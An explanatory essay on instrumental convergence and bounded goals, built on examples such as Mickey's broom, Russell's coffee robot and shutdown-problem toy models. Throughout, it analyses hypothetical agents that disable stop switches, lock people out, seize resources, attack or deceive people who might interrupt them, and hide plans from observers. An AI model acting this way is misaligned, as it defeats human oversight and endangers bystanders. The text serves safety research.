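# Why an agent that maximizes its chance of success can go to extremes over a small task

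## What it means to maximize the probability of success

In decision theory and AI research, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about an outcome, such as a person, a company, a chess program, or a robot that fetches coffee. An agent that maximizes its probability of success always takes the course of action most likely to succeed. On a small job this is often just ordinary competence, but since about 2008 some writers on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, have argued that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind could go to extremes. For example, a robot that ranks its options only by how likely each is to end with coffee on the desk will prefer having a spare robot in reserve to having none, and checking the finished cup ten times to checking it nine times, because each precaution makes success slightly more likely.

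The argument depends on exact meanings for some everyday words ("goal", "limited", "satisfied"), and it is easy to switch meanings without noticing.

### Expected utility

A plan is a course of action an agent could follow, including its responses to whatever happens along the way. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, though a machine's preferences need not involve feelings. In his 2017 talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a program with three parts. The first scores outcomes, the second calculates the score to expect from a given action, and the third searches through the possible actions and outputs one with a high expected score. Argmax is the mathematical term for the input that makes a function largest. Soares calls the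 third part "sorta-argmax" because no real machine has time to evaluate every action open to it.

Since the machine cannot be sure which outcome a plan will lead to, it takes an average, and weights each outcome by its probability. That average is the plan's expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes it, for an act A, as

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

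where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The encyclopedia's example is a walker who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60 per cent. Being dry but burdened with an umbrella is worth 5, being wet is worth 0, and being dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 whatever the weather does. Leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So the walker takes it. With a 40 per cent chance of rain the second figure would rise to 6, and the umbrella would stay at home.

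Now suppose the goal is all-or-nothing: worth 1 if the task succeeds, 0 if it fails, with nothing in between and nothing else counted. Then

EU(A) = P_A(success) × 1 + P_A(failure) × 0

EU(A) = P_A(success)

and "choose the plan with the highest expected utility" becomes "choose the plan most likely to succeed". There is no further trick in the mathematics.

If staying dry is the only thing that counts and the umbrella is sure to keep the rain off, taking it scores 1 and leaving it scores 1 minus the chance of rain. The walker therefore takes the umbrella even when the chance of rain is one in a million, because the nuisance of carrying it, which used to be reason enough to leave it at home on a fair day, no longer counts. Changing the size of the prize does not help. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which act ranks highest,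 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so a goal worth 1,000 for success and 200 for failure produces the same choices as one worth 1 and 0.

A maximizer picks the plan with the highest expected utility among those it can find, while a satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold, such as 0.95. Both walkers above are maximizers, but only one carries an umbrella under a clear sky, so the extremes come from maximizing combined with a utility function that counts only success.

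Whether a capable machine would be a maximizer at all is a separate question. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2009) argued that machines able to rewrite themselves would tend to become maximizers, because an agent whose choices are inconsistent with maximizing expected utility can lose resources and get nothing for them. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, paying for each leg, and never arrive anywhere better. He thought a machine that examined its own design would find such flaws and remove them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) was more cautious, arguing that an agent that never expects to meet anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and may save itself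 some thinking. Bostrom seems right, and Omohundro's argument also does not establish which utility function the machine would end up with, which could be one that penalizes effort.

Philosophers also dispute whether rationality requires maximizing expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. All but imprecise probabilities have little force when the goal is all-or-nothing. Such a goal has a top value of 1 and only one good at stake, and with just two possible outcomes even a very risk-averse agent does best by making the better one more likely. Imprecise probabilities remain a problem because an agent may be unable to rank two plans if it can say only that one works between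 90 and 99 per cent of the time and the other between 92 and 97.

The words "among those it can find" also matter. An ordinary chess program searches only over legal moves, so however hard it maximizes, it will never find a plan to disable the power switch. Sceptics have had this sort of program in mind. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, rejects as misguided the fear that a computer built to win at chess would threaten whatever stood in its way. That is surely correct about existing chess programs, but the argument concerns agents that model the wider world, including themselves, and search over actions in it.

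### Three ways a goal can be limited

"Fetch one cup of coffee" sounds limited, and it is, but the word covers several properties that need not come together.

The first is limited utility. The robot gets full credit for one coffee and no more for a second, whereas under the goal "make as many paperclips as possible", each further paperclip adds to the score. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls the capped kind a "satisficing utility function", in which an outcome is either satisfactory or not, and no outcome scores higher than a satisfactory one. The name can be confusing because an agent with a satisficing utility function need not be a satisficer. It can also be a maximizer, and problems arise when it is.

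A goal has limited scope when it concerns only a particular space and time, such as this desk, this cup, and the period before nine o'clock. These limits define what the goal is about, but they don't restrict where the agent may act to achieve it. Bostrom gives the extreme case of an agent that cares only about what happens within one small volume of space. It still has reason to gather resources from far outside that volume, in order to compute better ways of using it and to build defences around it. A deadline makes further precautions pointless once it has passed, because no action after nine o'clock can change whether the coffee was there in time. But the deadline doesn't limit what the agent does at half past eight, and the utility function doesn't count any mess that remains at ten.

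Limited effort means that past some point, working harder does not make a plan rank any higher. Arbital's definition of a task combines all of these limits, requiring that the goal can be satisfied as fully as possible within a bounded space, in a limited time and with limited effort. A companion entry, Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, adds the most important condition, which is that the agent should not keep ranking a finished task higher as more effort goes into it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability.) A goal that meets the whole definition is a task goal.

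The argument about small jobs depends on an agent having limited utility without limited effort. An outcome can score at most 1, which one coffee already earns, but the agent chooses among plans, and it scores each plan by its probability of success. A plan with a 0.99 probability of success scores lower than one with 0.999, and if certainty is out of reach, a better plan is always possible, at least in principle. If some plan had a probability of exactly 1, no other plan could beat it, and a low-effort plan that reached 1 would score as well as a high-effort one.

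Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* locates the difficulty in the word "just", as in an order to *just* paint all the cars on Earth pink. One way to get this wrong is to paint everything in the world pink. An agent that does so has understood the order and gets no extra credit for pink houses, but it paints them in case it is wrong about what counts as a car.

Limits on an agent's abilities are often confused with limits on its goal. In *Limited AGI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that a machine with limited jobs may need only limited material and cognitive powers, which could make it safer. A weak robot sent to fetch coffee does little harm whatever its utility function, but that is because the robot is weak, not because the task is small. Yudkowsky also warns that power is useful for so many purposes that designers would have to block the incentive to gain it throughout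 the system.

### Instrumental goals and safeguards

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Bostrom's example is filling out a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to fill one out for its own sake, but people with all sorts of aims do it every year because failing to would cause trouble that interferes with those aims. His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, raise the chances of success for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) concedes that the thesis fails for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, though he thinks these matter little for real systems.

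A safeguard is any action an agent takes to raise its probability of success above what doing the task once would give. For an all-or-nothing goal, if the plan succeeds with probability p without the safeguard and p′ with it, the safeguard's value to the agent is p′ − p. A maximizer subtracts nothing for the electricity used, the trouble caused or the alarm of bystanders, unless these make failure more likely. It also favors any increase in probability, however small, so a gain of one part in a billion decides between two otherwise equal plans.

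Safeguards fall into kinds according to when the agent takes them.

Before the task, the agent can prepare by studying the route, bringing a spare cup, acquiring better tools or more computing power, or setting up a backup that will take over if it breaks down. A tight deadline limits how much it can prepare, and the value of preparing depends on what it already has. Bostrom remarks that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may gain little from more knowledge of its own.

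While a task is under way, the agent takes precautions to protect the work. Soares repeats an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, in which a robot has to bring milk from the supermarket and its model of the world shows that one path is much safer than the other. The robot takes the safer path because it can't bring the milk if it is wrecked, not because it feels fear. Choosing a safe path is harmless, even welcome, but the same calculation applies to anything else that might stop the robot halfway, including people.

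After the task has apparently succeeded, the agent can still check the result repeatedly and guard it against later damage. Checking helps only because the agent could correct a failure, for example by fetching another coffee if the first cup turned out to contain tea. Looking at the cup does not itself make it more likely to contain coffee, and Bostrom notes that in formal models, information that will never affect a decision has no value. An agent with no way to correct a failure would therefore have no reason to look for one, though it might still have reason to guard a success.

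### A short history of the idea

The idea that a harmless goal might lead to drastic actions is older than the literature on AI safety. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, once suggested that a machine given the goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build computers to help it.

The modern discussion starts with Omohundro (2008), who claimed in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show tendencies such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless designers explicitly counteracted them. He called these tendencies "drives", a word Bostrom found unhelpful because it suggests human psychological urges. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot. Its goal is not a small task, because there is always another game to play and each adds to the score.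 The example therefore shows that innocent goals can be dangerous, but leaves open whether finite ones can be.

A footnote to Bostrom's 2012 paper describes a hypothetical agent that has made the 32 paperclips it was asked for and keeps testing them. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) raised the number to exactly one million and brought the example to a wide readership.

Yudkowsky then asked in his Arbital entries what a properly limited goal would look like. His entry with the pink cars, *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, published in March 2016, listed several research problems, including "mild optimization", which means getting a machine to do a job well enough and then stop. Soares stated the difficulty most compactly in a 2017 talk, using Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*. The broom's utility is bounded, but maximizing its expected utility still makes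 the goal open-ended.

The discussion included the off switch from the start. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro said that a chess robot would try to stop anyone who wanted to unplug it, and Soares spent a section of his talk on the difficulty of giving the broom a suspend button. Russell made the same point in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a robot that fetches coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off, so even this everyday errand gives it a reason to keep people away from the switch.

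## Filling the cauldron: why the work does not stop when it looks full

In Goethe's poem *Der Zauberlehrling* (1797), a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot make it stop. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026) retells the poem in a commentary on AI, and Disney's *Fantasia* gave the apprentice's part to Mickey Mouse. Yudkowsky (2016) turned the scene into a problem in decision theory in *AI Alignment*, a talk at Stanford, by writing down a utility function for the broom. Soares adapted his version from that talk. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's transcript of the talk, Yudkowsky admits that a cartoon is not evidence, but he thinks the flood is a plausible result of the utility function he gives.

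Goethe's apprentice has no command that will stop the broom. Yudkowsky and Soares give their broom a goal it can reach, filling the cauldron, which makes the flood harder to explain.

### Missing values and the drive for certainty

Mickey's scoring function has two lines. Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, the slides for his version, writes it as

U_broom = 1 if the cauldron is full

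U_broom = 0 if the cauldron is empty

Mickey's program searches for actions with a high expected score. At first this goes smoothly, but then the broom floods the workshop, even though it earns nothing for extra buckets. Soares gives two separate reasons for the flooding.

One problem is that Mickey left most of what he cares about out of the broom's utility function. On the slides, a person's utility function also gives 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one, but it subtracts 10 if the workshop floods, adds 0.2 if the result is funny, subtracts 1,000,000 if someone dies, and continues with "a whole lot more". Leaving these out would do no harm if the broom could only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, because the person and the broom both rank full above empty. In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky explains that the omissions matter when the broom has more options, such as pouring again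 into a full cauldron, and its highest-scoring option is no longer the one the person would choose. The depth of water on the workshop floor is an example of a general pattern that Soares quotes Russell describing. If an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimizes it will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

The other reason is that the broom maximizes its probability of success. Soares supposes that it already assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to the cauldron being full. If it has spare resources, it will look for ways to use them to raise that probability to 99.99 per cent or higher. The cauldron might have a leak, for example, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Soares told the magazine Nautilus that a flood is an excellent way to be more certain that the cauldron is full and will stay full.

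The broom would cause a flood because its utility function leaves out other things the person values and because it keeps trying to become more certain of success. Suppose more water would raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. Mickey's broom would pour it. A broom with the person's complete utility function would weigh that gain of 0.0009 against the 10 points it would lose in a flood, and would pour only if the extra water added less than a 0.00009 chance of flooding, about one in 11,000. It would still be a maximizer, but the floor would probably stay dry. So the danger comes from the combination of missing values and the drive for certainty. Soares argues that when a goal is open-ended, even small errors in the scoring function can have large effects.

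A designer might subtract a general penalty for changing the world instead of listing everything Mickey cares about. Yudkowsky tries a score of 1 − Impact for a full cauldron and 0 − Impact for an empty one, which requires a definition of impact. One option is to count everything the broom's actions affect. This works while the broom has a crude model of the world, but once it learns about gravity, every movement affects every particle, so all actions get the same penalty. Another option is to measure how far things end up from where they would have been if the broom had done nothing. But then an agent that cured a patient's cancer would have a reason to make sure the patient died anyway, to keep the death statistics unchanged. And if the weather is chaotic enough for any action to change it completely within a year, the penalty for rearranging the atmosphere may be no larger than the penalty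 for leaving it alone. In 2016 Yudkowsky called impact penalties a wide-open problem, so they are not an easy way to make up for the values missing from the broom's score.

In Soares's account, Mickey wanted the broom to fill the cauldron without trying too hard. A person doing the job would eventually get bored. Soares notes that a programmer could make the broom tire too, but doesn't have to, and that making the broom better at finding high-scoring actions doesn't change how it scores them.

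### From a limited goal to an endless series of plans

Arbital's entry on tasks sets the limits of the job more carefully and reaches the same result. It adds a deadline of 1 pm, so the utility of an outcome o is

U_cauldron(o) = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by 1 pm

U_cauldron(o) = 0 otherwise

This goal has limited scope and utility, and with a 90 per cent mark, the cauldron need not even be full to the brim. It looks like a task that limited effort could complete.

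Even when the cauldron looks full, the broom cannot assign a probability of exactly 1 to the cauldron being full, because the broom's camera may be faulty or its memory may hold a false record. This follows Cromwell's rule, the advice never to give a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they were mistaken. The rule exists because under Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, a probability that starts at 1 stays at 1 whatever happens. A broom that was certain the cauldron was full would remain certain even if it saw the water drain away.

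A broom that starts out less than certain that the cauldron is full can't become certain by looking. Suppose it begins by treating "full" and "not full" as equally likely, and its camera gives a wrong answer once in a hundred looks, with each error independent of the others. Each look that shows a full cauldron multiplies the odds that it is full by 99. Three such looks raise the odds to 99 to 1, then 9,801 to 1, then 970,299 to 1, but some chance of error always remains. With a real camera, the errors may not be independent, since a jammed camera will show the same false picture every time.

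The broom therefore always has some doubt left. If more work can always reduce that doubt, there is an endless series of plans π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each more laborious than the last, with

E[U_cauldron | π₁] < E[U_cauldron | π₂] < E[U_cauldron | π₃] < …

where E[U_cauldron | π] is the expected utility of following plan π. The gains can shrink towards nothing, but the broom still ranks each plan above the one before. Arbital's broom goes on adding buckets up to the maximum effort it can exert.

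The same reasoning gives a general test for whether an agent will use all the energy within its reach. It will if, for every plan that leaves some energy unused, it prefers another plan that uses one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule), because then no plan that leaves energy unused can be its top choice.

Cromwell's rule implies that the probability of success is below 1, but not that any action can raise it, so the rule doesn't show that an agent meets this condition. If the only remaining doubt were whether a meteorite will hit the workshop in the next minute, the broom could do nothing about it. Arbital claims only that there *can* be an endless series of better plans, and whether there is one depends on the broom's environment.

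### Five plans for one cauldron

The following example and its figures are invented. Effort is in arbitrary units, and each plan includes all the measures of the plans above it. The cauldron must still be full at 1 pm. If it only had to be full at some earlier moment, the broom would have no reason to guard it afterwards.

| Plan | What the broom does | Probability of success | Total effort | Gain in probability per added unit of effort |
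|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fills the cauldron once | 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 |
| B | Also looks, and tops up if necessary | 0.995 | 2 | 0.025 |
| C | Also adds a sensor and stands guard | 0.999 | 10 | 0.0005 |
| D | Also locks people out and disables the stop switch | 0.9999 | 100 | 0.00001 |
| E | Also seizes the town's water | 0.99999 | 10,000 | 0.000000009 |

Most people would want plan A or plan B. The maximizing broom chooses plan E because it has the highest probability of success, and nothing else in the table affects its choice. Plan E takes 9,900 more units of effort than plan D and reduces the failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. Each of those extra units raises the probability of success by less than a two-millionth of what the broom gained by looking and topping up. If a plan F had a 0.999991 probability of success but took a billion units, the broom would choose it over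 plan E.

The broom compares complete plans at the start, so it may lock the doors before it has carried any water.

The result is very different under the person's utility function on Soares's slides, which subtracts 1,000,000 for a death. Plan D raises the probability of success by 0.0009 over plan C, so it is worth choosing only if it adds less than about one chance in a billion of killing someone. With Yudkowsky's smaller penalty of 1,000, the limit is about one in a million. If there were a fire, the added risk from locking people out of a building and away from its water supply could easily exceed either limit.

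The later plans are more drastic because they address the failures that earlier plans leave. Plan A fails 3,000 times in 100,000 attempts. Suppose 2,500 of those failures are spills and miscounts, which the broom can correct by looking in the cauldron. Another 400 are slow leaks and accidental knocks, which a sensor and a guard will catch. In 90 cases a person empties the cauldron or stops the broom, in 9 the workshop runs out of water, and 1 has a cause that none of the plans can prevent.

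People cause 90 failures under each of plans A, B and C. That is 3 per cent of the 3,000 failures under plan A, 18 per cent of the 500 under plan B and 90 per cent of the 100 under plan C. Their share grows because the broom has dealt with nearly everything else. Once plan D has removed the risk from people, nine of the last ten failures come from a shortage of water, and the remedy for that is outside the workshop, in the town's supply.

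The early plans look like good workmanship because common faults tend to have easy, local fixes. After those are fixed, the remaining risks are rare faults and other people, including Mickey, who has his hand on the stop switch. If nobody could enter the workshop or control it from outside, people could not cause a failure, and locking the door would gain nothing.

### What the argument assumes

An argument with a drastic conclusion is easier to judge when its premises are explicit. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent may conclude that its real goal is the reward signal itself, and then act to control that signal. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay by one of the three, says the paper identifies six assumptions that together imply that a sufficiently advanced agent,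 planning over the long term in an unknown environment, would cause everyone to die. It then assigns a probability to each assumption.

The cauldron argument needs four premises: no other goal competes for the broom's resources, the broom has resources to spare, its search finds the drastic plans, and each safeguard removes more risk than it adds. If any of these is false, the broom may stop at a less drastic plan or not go to extremes at all.

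Other goals can make the broom stop early. Suppose it also earns one point if the floor is clean by 1 pm, and that spending plan C's eight extra units of effort on the floor would raise the chance of this by 0.1. Standing guard would then give up 0.1 expected points to gain only 0.004, so the broom chooses plan B. People often avoid excessive precautions because they, too, have other things to do. But once the floor is clean, the broom has spare effort again. A measure that helps with both jobs, such as locking out people with muddy boots, also becomes more attractive than it was when the broom only had to fill the cauldron.

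Soares states the premise about spare resources himself when he says his broom has extra resources "lying around". A broom with only 50 units of effort can't get past plan C. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky imagines in the MIRI transcript a robot with galactic-scale technology that dumps enormous volumes of water on the cauldron for a tiny gain in probability. Between these cases, much depends on whether the agent can acquire more resources than its designers gave it, and whether doing so would help. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the general claim that power is valuable to agents with many different goals. The cauldron argument concerns one known goal, so instead of that general claim it needs the particular claim that seizing the town's water would make this broom more likely to succeed. Someone has to establish that for each case.

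To go to extremes, an agent also has to find the drastic plans. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) models a decision-maker that draws options at random until its resources run out. The more it draws, the closer it comes to the true maximum, though the gains diminish. For example, if scores are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the best of 9 draws averages 0.9, the best of 99 averages 0.99, and the best of 999 averages 0.999. But diminishing gains don't make a maximizer stop unless its utility function penalizes searching.

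A weak search may return plan B only because it never found plan D. Someone who watched the broom choose B a thousand times could easily mistake this for moderation. The result may be what Yudkowsky calls a "context disaster", in which the best plan within a narrow range of options is beneficial, but the system becomes more capable and the best plan within its wider range is harmful.

The broom must also be able to estimate the value of the plans it finds. Nobody fills enough cauldrons to directly measure the difference between one failure in 10,000 and one in 100,000, so the broom would need a very good model of rare events. With rough estimates, it might wrongly rank plan E below plan D, and the town would keep its water. It might also overrate plan E, or some worse plan, and choose it for a gain in probability that doesn't exist.

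### Safeguards that backfire

A safeguard can also create new ways to fail. In the example above, locking people out prevents 90 failures in 100,000. Suppose it also alarms the neighbours, and in 200 cases in 100,000 they break down the door and empty the cauldron. Plan D then has a 0.9979 probability of success, lower than plan C's 0.999. Plan E also includes the locked doors, so its probability is only 0.99799. The maximizer therefore chooses plan C, although its goal has not changed.

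Adding more of the same safeguard can have this effect too. When the brooms multiply in *Fantasia*, Yudkowsky explains in the MIRI transcript, each new one makes it a little more likely that the cauldron ends up full. But every broom in the workshop can also knock the cauldron over. Suppose each broom has a 0.97 chance of being able to fill the cauldron and a 0.0005 chance of tipping it over for good, all independently. With n brooms, the probability of success is

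(1 − 0.03ⁿ) × 0.9995ⁿ

This gives a chance of success of 0.9695 with one broom, 0.9981 with two, 0.9985 with three and 0.9980 with four. The fourth broom lowers that chance, so a maximizer with accurate figures would stop at three.

In reliability engineering, a common-mode error is a fault that disables every component at once. Scott Sagan, who studies the safety of nuclear facilities, illustrated it with aircraft engines. An extra engine makes it less likely that all of them will stop, but it could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. In 2004 he applied the idea to guards, since each new guard might be an infiltrator.

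*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's reasoning with a simulation of a simple security system, and the results supported two of his three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. In the model, hiring more guards stretches the capacity to supervise them, so each guard becomes more likely to be an infiltrator. Security improves at first, then declines before it reaches the level the administrators want. They respond by hiring still more guards, which reduces security further, and only their budget limit stops them. The model is deliberately simplified, and data on real security forces are scarce, so it shows how extra guards could do harm but not how often they do.

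In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replied to Sagan that such arguments prove only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. Extra guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Likewise, the fourth broom does harm, but three are far better than one. Particular safeguards can be ruled out because they backfire, but that is no general reason to do a job once and stop.

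A capable agent would not have to give up on a safeguard just because its first version backfired. It could keep the fourth broom in a cupboard until the others had failed. It could also lock the doors without the neighbours noticing, which would be worse for everyone else than locking them openly. A maximizer has a reason to hide any plan whose only flaw is that people would react to it.

The premise is also about the agent's estimates of risk, which may be wrong. An agent that overlooks a safeguard's side effects will keep adding safeguards while its real chance of success falls, much as the simulated administrators kept hiring. The extreme plan would harm people without making the cauldron more likely to be full.

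### Parts of the system that maximize something else

A system can cause similar trouble even if its main goal is properly limited. Soares warns that some of its subprocesses, the smaller programs that do part of its work, may maximize objectives of their own, such as the efficient use of memory. If the designers don't understand the system well enough to notice, he argues, it may not matter how safe the main goal is. In his slides, he therefore requires "nothing open-ended anywhere", in the subprocesses as well as in the main goal.

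Suppose Mickey corrects the main goal by letting the broom accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. The broom fills the cauldron and stops carrying water. But a memory manager inside it scores its own plans by how much memory they free, and it can always free a little more. Even after the broom has stopped, the memory manager might delete old camera footage, then move files to other machines in the workshop, then take control of machines elsewhere to make room for more files.

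*Embedded Agency* (2019), which examines agents that are part of the world they act on, describes a related danger. An agent may create other optimizers as subroutines, intentionally or not. If these become powerful and their goals differ from the agent's, they could threaten both the main task and the people who set it.

Many ordinary programs already reduce memory use or running time. They don't take over other machines because, like chess programs, they choose from a narrow set of operations. The warning matters for a subprocess that can search over actions in the wider world. Designers could keep such searches narrow or give each subprocess a goal it can fully achieve with limited effort. The memory manager's goal might be to free one gigabyte and then stop, provided it does not also try to make certain that the gigabyte is free.

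## Fetching the coffee: removing threats while the task is under way

Stuart Russell's version of the argument starts with the people who might interfere, whereas Mickey's broom locks people out only after it has dealt with spills and leaks. Russell's 2016 *Scientific American* article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, describes a robot whose "sole directive" is to fetch coffee. This gives the robot a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. The incentive arises even if nobody builds in a wish to survive, because the robot can't fetch the coffee once it has been switched off.

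In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) applies the same reasoning to curing cancer, calculating the digits of pi, and almost any other definite objective. He sums this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In the slides for a 2020 talk, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell has the robot conclude that it must also Taser all the other customers in Starbucks, presumably because they are in its way. The joke makes a fair point, since an off switch is only one of the things that can stop a robot from fetching coffee.

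The slogan implies that the robot has to keep running until it delivers the coffee, but not that it has to disable its off switch. That follows only if a person might use the switch and the robot would gain more than it loses by disabling it.

### A toy decision problem

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public argument on Facebook from September 2019. It began when Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who worked at Facebook, posted an opinion piece he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Russell replied that it is trivial to construct a toy Markov decision process in which a robot attacks a person purely to fetch coffee. A Markov decision process is a model that lists the states an environment can be in, the actions open to the agent in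 each state, the probability of each next state, and the rewards.

Here is such a problem with invented numbers. Delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and nothing else has any value to it. If it sets off at once, there is a 0.02 chance that a person will switch it off on the way, and otherwise it will deliver the coffee. The robot also has a button that switches off the person, which removes that chance.

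Leave the button alone: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98

Press the button: 1 × 1 = 1

The robot presses, and it would also press if the chance were 0.000002, because a maximizer acts on any gain in probability. Russell said that nobody could rebut this because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

Now suppose the designers subtract a penalty k for pressing the button. Pressing is then worth 1 − k, so the robot leaves the button alone if k is greater than 0.02 and has no preference if k is exactly 0.02. A penalty worth slightly more than one-fiftieth of a cup of coffee prevents the attack, which makes the problem look easy to fix.

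Pressing may also backfire, like the broom's locked doors. Suppose it creates a new risk r that the errand will fail. If p is the chance that someone switches the robot off when it leaves the button alone, pressing is worth 1 − r − k and not pressing is worth 1 − p, so the robot presses when

r + k < p

Russell's example sets r and k to zero, so any positive p is enough to make the robot press the button. His word "necessarily" is correct for that case, but many Markov decision processes also value a later reward less than an earlier one. If pressing takes one time step and each step of delay multiplies the value of the coffee by 0.95, pressing is worth 0.95. That is less than the value of setting off at once, so the robot does not press the button. With a multiplier of 0.99, it does.

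Instead of penalizing the robot for resisting, designers could try giving it a reward c whenever someone switches it off. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.98 + 0.02c, pressing it is still worth 1, and provoking the person into using the off switch is worth c. If c is below 1, the robot disables the person. If c is above 1, it gets itself switched off and doesn't fetch the coffee. If c is exactly 1, it is indifferent, and any further consideration, however slight, could decide what it does. So Russell overstated the case when he told Vanity Fair that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself. A goal that rewards shutdown more than coffee is one of the "perverse" exceptions that Omohundro conceded.

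In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves a more general version of this. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. It will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and try to cause it if it prefers the other outcome. The proof replaces the assumption that the agent maximizes expected utility with six weaker conditions, such as transitive preferences and the ability to think one step ahead. Another condition is that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button as such, and the penalty k works by breaking that condition. Thornley doubts that this can be relied on in practice. Engineers can't yet explain or predict what a trained system will do, and "interfering with the button" is a complicated concept, so they would struggle to be confident that a system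 has learned a general enough and strong enough aversion to it.

### What a short errand changes

The longer an errand lasts, the more time someone has to stop it. Suppose the 0.02 chance of being switched off was for a ten-minute trip, and that a person is equally likely to switch the robot off in each minute that it is running. The chance is then about 0.002 for a one-minute trip, 0.11 for an hour and 0.70 for ten hours. For each trip, the penalty needed to keep the robot from pressing is equal to this chance.

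A short task therefore gives the robot less to gain from removing a threat. There is still some gain while any chance of interference remains, so with r and k at zero the robot still presses the button. But when the gain is small, a small drawback can outweigh it. If the detour to the button adds a 0.01 chance of missing a deadline, the robot will make the detour on the ten-minute errand but not on the one-minute errand. Thornley calls such drawbacks "resource-preserving reasons" to leave a button alone, and argues that they cannot be relied on for agents that plan ahead. A more patient agent will give up more now to prevent a shutdown later, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

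Testing only on short errands can also mislead designers about their safeguards. With a penalty of 0.05, the robot leaves the button alone on errands of up to about 25 minutes. A company that tested it only on ten-minute trips would never see it press the button. On an hour-long errand, the robot would press the button before leaving, even though its goal and penalty were the same.

### Would designers leave the safeguards out?

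LeCun did not dispute the arithmetic. He argued that the example would matter only in a fantasy world whose engineers were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and foolish enough to give it an objective without safeguards. Cars without brakes would kill people too, he said, but manufacturers fit brakes. If a safeguard proved inadequate, designers could add new terms to the objective, much as laws and education modify what people want. As a last resort, a second machine built solely to neutralize the first would win, because specialized machines beat general ones. (He also held that the robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee, a claim that belongs with the paperclip example in the next section.)

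In terms of the toy problem, LeCun was saying that k would never be zero. Zador's objection was about r. He argued that killing people is risky for a robot that isn't omnipotent, because they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. An omnipotent robot would have endless alternatives that worked just as well, such as an impenetrable force field around its off switch.

Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. Both men had a point. The argument supports the conclusion that the robot will look for some way to keep people from stopping it. It does not support Russell's stronger remark to Vanity Fair that the robot is "going to kill you" if you threaten it on the way, because a maximizer chooses whichever method has the lowest r + k, and killing someone is seldom the least risky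 way to protect an errand. Retaliation is also a poor deterrent on a short errand, because punishment affects this robot's choices only if it would come before the coffee is delivered.

Russell replied to LeCun that companies already deploy powerful systems with bad objectives. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximizing clicks some years earlier. Russell asked why, and answered that clicks had been the wrong objective, in a system that was not very intelligent but reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun thought the episode showed the process working, since Facebook noticed the side effects and changed the objective.

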